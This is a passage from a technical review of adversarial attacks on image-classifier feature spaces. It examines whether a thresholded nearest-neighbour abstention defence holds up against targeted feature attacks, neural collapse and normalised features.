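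The search did not use labels. Even so, for 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, CaffeNet never gave the altered picture the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. For other networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the altered picture got the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

In a test with more than 20,000 pairs, the altered picture was often the guide's nearest neighbour. It was also much closer to the guide than pictures of the guide's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. These distances are more worrying than a wrong label alone. A linear last layer also labels inputs far from any training data, so a wrong label would not show that the thresholded rule fails. Suppose a typical dog is 10 away from the closest training dog, and an altered cat is 4 away from the training dog that served as its guide. With a threshold τ that accepts most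 natural dogs, the rule also accepts the altered cat and labels it "dog". To reject the cat, the designer would have to lower τ to 4, which would also reject most real dogs.

Sabour and colleagues also compared the three nearest neighbours of the altered picture with those of its guide. On CaffeNet, all three were the same for 71% of pairs, and at least two for 95%. On a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, the figures were 91% and 100%.

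A more elaborate detector might look for other signs that the features are unnatural. To test for such signs, the researchers fitted a flat surface to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and measured how well it accounted for the altered picture, the other five neighbours, and the neighbours ranked 41st to 50th. The surface accounted well for the altered picture. Another test, which compared the directions from each point to its neighbours, gave a very similar result. The researchers conclude that the altered pictures are not outliers, which is a problem for any defence that relies on rejecting novel inputs.

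The directions of these attacks are very far from random. When Sabour and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by at most 5, the attack removed at least a fifth of the distance to the guide in 99.9% of pairs. This requires the features to move within 53° of the direction to the guide. The probability that a random line in 4,096 dimensions comes that close to a given direction is below 10⁻³⁹⁶. The error bound with κ allows for some preference among directions, but if each attack used a single line, κ would have to be above 10³⁹⁶ to explain this result.

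The assumption is more plausible for an attacker who doesn't know the network. When Sabour and colleagues tested altered pictures on networks other than the one they were made for, those networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually did not give them the guide's label. Whether the thresholded rule would refuse such pictures depends on how close their features on the new network come to the training points of a wrong class. The random-subspace model differs from this case because its adversary knows the network but still cannot aim, whereas real attackers use their knowledge of the network to aim.

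Balcan and colleagues answer such objections by saying that their model is an abstraction and that no defence works if the adversary can move features far in every direction. This is a good reason to study a restricted adversary, but it is not evidence that real attackers are restricted in this way. However, the networks in the 2016 experiments had only ordinary training, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could steer the features of an adversarially trained network.

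### Attacks on deep nearest-neighbour classifiers

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked a defence that resembles the thresholded rule. The defence, by Papernot and McDaniel, finds the 75 nearest training examples at every layer of a network and predicts a label from their labels. It also gives each prediction a credibility score, which is low if more neighbours disagree with the label than is usual for held-out natural inputs. Papernot and McDaniel hoped that adversarial examples would have low credibility, so that a designer could reject them.

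Papernot and McDaniel had tested the defence against an attack designed for it, which had little success. That attack alters an input to resemble a single picture of another class at the network's first layer. Sitawarin and Wagner designed an attack that uses many training examples and all the layers. They tested both attacks on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the size of each change to an image as its straight-line length over all pixels.

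| Attack | Limit on the change | Accuracy | Mean size of successful changes | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% | – | 0.66 |
| Earlier attack | 0.2 per pixel | 88.9% | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| New attack | 0.2 per pixel | 17.4% | 3.5 | 0.10 |
| Earlier attack | size of about 3.5 | 50.0% | 3.4 | 0.14 |
| New attack | size of about 3.5 | 0.6% | 3.4 | 0.38 |

With the same limit per pixel, accuracy was 88.9% under one attack and 17.4% under the other, so a defence's measured robustness can depend heavily on how well the attacker has adapted to it. When Sitawarin and Wagner raised the limit to 0.3 per pixel, accuracy fell to zero. A few of these errors may be understandable, because some of the altered digits are ambiguous even to people, such as a 4 whose closed top makes it look like a 9.

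Rejecting inputs with credibility below 0.1 helped, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 98.8% to 91.2%, which is poor for such an easy task. Of the adversarial examples, 28% of those made with a limit of 0.2 and 43% of those made with a limit of 0.3 still passed this threshold. Combined with the accuracies under attack, these rates give a robust error of roughly 23% at the lower limit and 43% at the higher one. The attack was not designed to raise credibility, so one that was might get more examples past the threshold. Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility a better warning sign than the confidence scores of ordinary networks.

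This is not a direct test of the thresholded rule, because credibility depends on the neighbours' labels and the rule depends on the distance to the closest neighbour. However, in the example that Sitawarin and Wagner show in detail, most neighbours at the first layer still had the right label, while almost all had the wrong label at the last layer, which is the only layer the thresholded rule uses.

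The same experiments support the idea that large feature movements make networks vulnerable. Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw pixels, where a small change to the picture is always a small movement. With a limit of 0.2 per pixel, its accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 17.4% for the version with deep features. Without a fixed limit, successful attacks changed the picture by an average of 6.6 for the pixel classifier and 2.2 for the deep one. The attack on the pixel classifier was not guaranteed to find the smallest change, so the true gap may be narrower.

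### How many directions a small change controls

The thresholded rule fails even against a random subspace if the subspace's dimension, n3, is too high. The input size does not keep n3 low, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and the networks in the experiments produce only 512 features, so an attacker could in principle control all 512. Balcan and colleagues simulated adversaries with 1 to 200 directions, but they chose these numbers rather than measuring them on a network.

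A researcher can estimate the real number of directions from the network's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel. Its singular values show how strongly the network stretches small changes in different directions. If the attacker may make a change of length 1 and the largest singular values are 50, 30 and 12, the features can move by about 50, 30 and 12 in three perpendicular directions. If the other classes are 20 away, only the movements in the first two directions are long enough to reach them on their own. The Jacobian describes only very small changes, so a researcher would have to check the result with changes of the full permitted size.

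The experiments with guide pictures give some indirect evidence. Moving within a random subspace can typically reduce the distance to a fixed point to √(1 − n3/n2) of its original value. In 4,096 dimensions, an attacker would need about 1,475 random directions to reduce the distance to 0.8 of what it was, and 3,072 to halve it. The attacks that ended closer to the guide than its natural neighbours may have required even more.

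Another explanation needs far fewer directions. Natural pictures may differ from each other mainly in a small part of the feature space, and attacks may move features within that same part. The attacker could then get close to many different guides with a modest number of well-placed directions. This explanation fits the finding that the altered pictures look natural in feature space. It also fits work by Xu and others, cited by Balcan and colleagues, in which the feature directions open to an attacker correspond to styles such as vivid colours or sharp outlines.

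The distinction matters because, under the second explanation, randomness can help in fewer dimensions. Suppose all natural features vary in the same 50 of 512 dimensions, the adversary gets 20 random directions within those 50, and τ is half of r. The adversary then comes within τ of a given training point with probability about 1 in 9,000, so the union bound over 50,000 training points exceeds 1 and is useless. If the 20 directions were random in all 512 dimensions, the probability would be below 10⁻¹³². Using the full number of features in the error bound can therefore make it far too optimistic.

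### How far the features move

Sabour and colleagues also measured feature movement against the average distance between the features of two pictures in the source's class. With changes of up to 10 per pixel value, which people can hardly see, 92% of the altered pictures moved farther than that average from their source.

This supports the premise that small changes cause large movements, but these movements are far shorter than those in the impossibility proof. An attacker aiming at a guide has no reason to go farther than the guide. The earlier reach calculation shows that an adversary who can move features only as far as the gap between two classes almost never crosses a flat boundary along a random line in 512 dimensions. The attacks with guides succeeded because of their direction, so the impossibility theorem does not explain their success. These attacks also do not show how far an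 attacker could push the features if distance were the only goal.

Other work suggests that attackers can disrupt features without a target. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2019 attack by Ganeshan and Babu that corrupts the features at every layer and works against various defences. But applying the impossibility theorem requires knowing how far such attacks move inputs in feature space relative to the gap between classes.

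The global Lipschitz constant is of little use for this comparison because it covers every possible input, including meaningless noise. A local Lipschitz constant covers only the pictures in a small ball around a given input. If it is 10 and the attacker can change the picture by up to 1.5, the features can move by at most 15. If every training point of another class is more than 15 + τ away in feature space, the thresholded rule is safe on this input even against an attacker who can choose the direction in which the features move. According to Balcan and colleagues, local conditions like this typically lead to better performance than a limit on the global constant.

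The way a network computes its features can also limit movement. AlexNet sets negative features to zero, so a feature that is zero can only rise. Along a random line, about half of the zero features would rise and the others would become negative, which is impossible. If F(x) has 100 zeros, the probability that a random line through it contains another possible feature vector is about 10⁻³⁰.

If all the features are positive, the adversary can move only a limited distance along a typical line before a feature reaches zero. Suppose all 512 features equal 1, so that F(x) has length 22.6. Along a typical random line, at least one feature reaches zero after a move of about 7.5, a third of that length. A real attacker can still change the features a great deal by raising some and setting others to zero, but the points reached this way do not form a line through F(x).

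Such limits on movement leave the defence intact but undermine the impossibility proof, because the wrong labels it relies on mostly lie in regions far beyond the data. If no picture can produce features in those regions, their labels don't matter. Balcan and colleagues accept that real networks limit the movement and present unlimited movement as a clean theoretical model.

### Features on a sphere

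Some classifiers divide each feature vector by its length before they compare distances. The vectors then lie on a sphere of radius 1, where no two points are more than 2 apart. The defence by Papernot and McDaniel does this implicitly by using cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The CIFAR-10 experiments with the thresholded rule cannot have used such features. With τ = 3.0, the rule would never abstain on this sphere, but it abstained on 2.2% of pictures with the self-supervised network.

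An adversary can still have unlimited movement when the classifier normalises the features. Suppose the adversary can move the original features any distance along a direction v, and the classifier then divides them by their length. This maps the line of possible moves to half of a great circle, running from −v through the normalised original point to v. The impossibility theorem still applies, because the division and the labelling together form a classifier on the original feature space.

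In this case, the relevant distance is the length of the move relative to the length of F(x). A move at right angles to F(x) turns the normalised vector by 45° if the move is as long as F(x), and by 84° if it is ten times as long. If two classes lie at right angles to each other with a flat boundary midway between them, a random line in 512 dimensions typically reaches the boundary at a distance of about 24 times the length of F(x). Normalising the features therefore does not make the random attack easier.

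The error bound changes slightly because the adversary now only has to match the direction of a wrong-class training point. Let θ be the angle between F(x) and the closest such point, and let φ be the angle between two points on the sphere that are τ apart. If no training point is more than 90° from F(x), which always holds for features without negative numbers, the cone argument gives a robust error of at most

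m(sin φ / sin θ)^(n2 − 2)

for one random direction, as long as φ is smaller than θ. The table compares this with the original bound for 512 dimensions, 50,000 training points and r = 1, which corresponds to an angle of 60°.

| τ | Bound for original features | Bound for normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹²⁵ |
| 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |

The defence becomes weaker but still works very well against a random line.

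The result is different if the adversary moves features that are already normalised and has to stay on the sphere. A line through a point of the sphere meets the sphere in only one other point. In 512 dimensions, this point is typically 0.06 away, so an adversary with one random direction can do almost nothing and the impossibility theorem no longer holds. With n3 directions, the farthest the adversary can move is typically about 2√(n3/n2), or 1 for 128 of 512 directions. A designer who applies the theory to normalised features therefore has to decide which of these adversaries is realistic. An attacker who changes pictures acts before normalisation, because the network computes the original features first.

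### Separation and neural collapse

Balcan and colleagues support the separation assumption with neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. In neural collapse, each class's training pictures gather around a single point in feature space. If new pictures also landed close to their class's point, r would be about the distance between two class points, and the designer could choose a very small τ.

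New pictures may not collapse even when the training pictures do. A large network can learn to place every training picture at the right point, including the unusual ones, without learning where to place other unusual pictures. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, even the network trained with labels put 5.7% of the test pictures closer to a training picture of another class than to any training picture of their own class.

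Those experiments also show that the training data had not fully collapsed. With τ = 2.0, deleting training points within σ = 1.8 of another class reduced the supervised network's robust error from 33.4% to 22.0%, so some training images of different classes must have been less than 1.8 apart. Balcan and colleagues introduced deletion for this case. If the training points of each class had been in practically the same place, deletion would have changed nothing until σ reached the gap between classes.

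But collapse can make deletion less useful. Suppose the training set contains a cat picture labeled "dog". If the network fits this label, it moves the picture's features close to those of the dogs and far from those of the other cats. Deletion then keeps the picture, because no picture with a different label is close to it. A new cat picture that resembles it may also end up among the dogs, where the rule labels it "dog" instead of abstaining. A designer could look for such labeling mistakes with a network that wasn't trained on the pictures being checked.

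A change in the data can break the separation as well. Suppose the cats are at 0 and the dogs at 10 along some direction, with τ = 4, and the network has trained only on pictures taken in clear weather. If fog moves a cat's features to 5, the rule abstains, and if it moves them to 7, the rule answers "dog" even without an attack. Tests on clear pictures would reveal neither problem. To find out which is more common, the designer has to measure how far the features of foggy pictures are from the right and wrong classes.

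Strong collapse also conflicts with the assumption about dimension, because the best separation can come with a space too small for random directions to give much protection. Ten class points span at most nine dimensions, however many features the network has. If attacked features also stay within those nine dimensions, as the results on natural-looking attacks suggest they might, the relevant n2 is 9. Suppose each of the nine wrong class points is r away and τ is half of r. Against one random direction, the robust error is then at most 9 × 0.5⁸, or 3.5%, which may be acceptable, but with three random directions the union bound is already about 28%.

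### Measuring the direction distribution

A researcher could test the assumption about directions on a trained network as follows.

1. Take a few thousand held-out pictures. For each one, find the small changes that move its features farthest, without aiming at any class. The number of independent directions in which the features move a significant distance is an estimate of n3.
2. Find the closest training point of another class, and compute the share of the squared distance to it that lies within those directions.
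3. Compare the shares with those for a random subspace, which average n3/n2.
4. Repeat the second step with training points of the same class, to see whether the attack directions favour other classes or simply follow the natural variation in the data.

With 100 of 512 directions, for example, the share for a random subspace is about 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.025. An average of 0.5 over thousands of pictures would rule out random directions. It would be encouraging if the average were near 0.20, but a small group of pictures with much higher shares could still cause errors, so the researcher should check the whole distribution.

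The researcher can also estimate a minimum for κ. If an event with probability p under uniform directions happens in a fraction q of the measured cases, κ must be at least q/p. Suppose each attack has one direction, all the training points in question are at distance r, and τ = 0.9r. A random line then comes within τ of a given training point with probability at most 4 × 10⁻²⁴. If this happens for even one picture in 1,000, κ is at least 2 × 10²⁰.

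This method can only give a lower limit for κ, because in 512 dimensions the attack directions could be concentrated in a cone so narrow that a million measurements all miss it. The reachable directions are also fixed for a given picture and network, rather than drawn as a new subspace for each attack. The model can be realistic only in the sense that these directions vary from picture to picture as if they were random, so a result for one set of pictures may not hold for another.

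It is also important to test the complete rule against an attacker who changes pictures and knows τ, σ and the training set. This test counts wrong answers directly, without an estimate of κ. But a low count proves little if the attack is weak, as Sitawarin and Wagner show.

### Guarantees without random directions

Some guarantees for abstention let the adversary move inputs in any direction but require other knowledge. In the 2020 work of Goldwasser and others, the learner receives all the test inputs in advance, without their labels, and then makes few mistakes and refuses few natural inputs. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, object that this is often unrealistic and study inputs that arrive one at a time. An adversary may insert any inputs it likes, and the learner may abstain on these without penalty. The learner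 sees the correct label after each round. If it knows the distribution of natural inputs, its wrong answers and its refusals of natural inputs add up to O(d² log T) over T rounds, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the possible labelling rules can give every combination of two labels. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, the bound is O(√(T log T)) for d = 1, and there is a similar bound for rules that label everything inside a box as positive. These results don't contradict the statement by Balcan and colleagues that no defence survives free movement in all directions, because Goel and colleagues assume that a single fixed function gives every input its correct label. If an attacker gives a cat exactly the same features as a dog, no function of the features can label both correctly. For the guarantees to apply, the learner would have to work with the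 pictures themselves, and the correct labelling of pictures would have to belong to a known class of rules with a small VC dimension.
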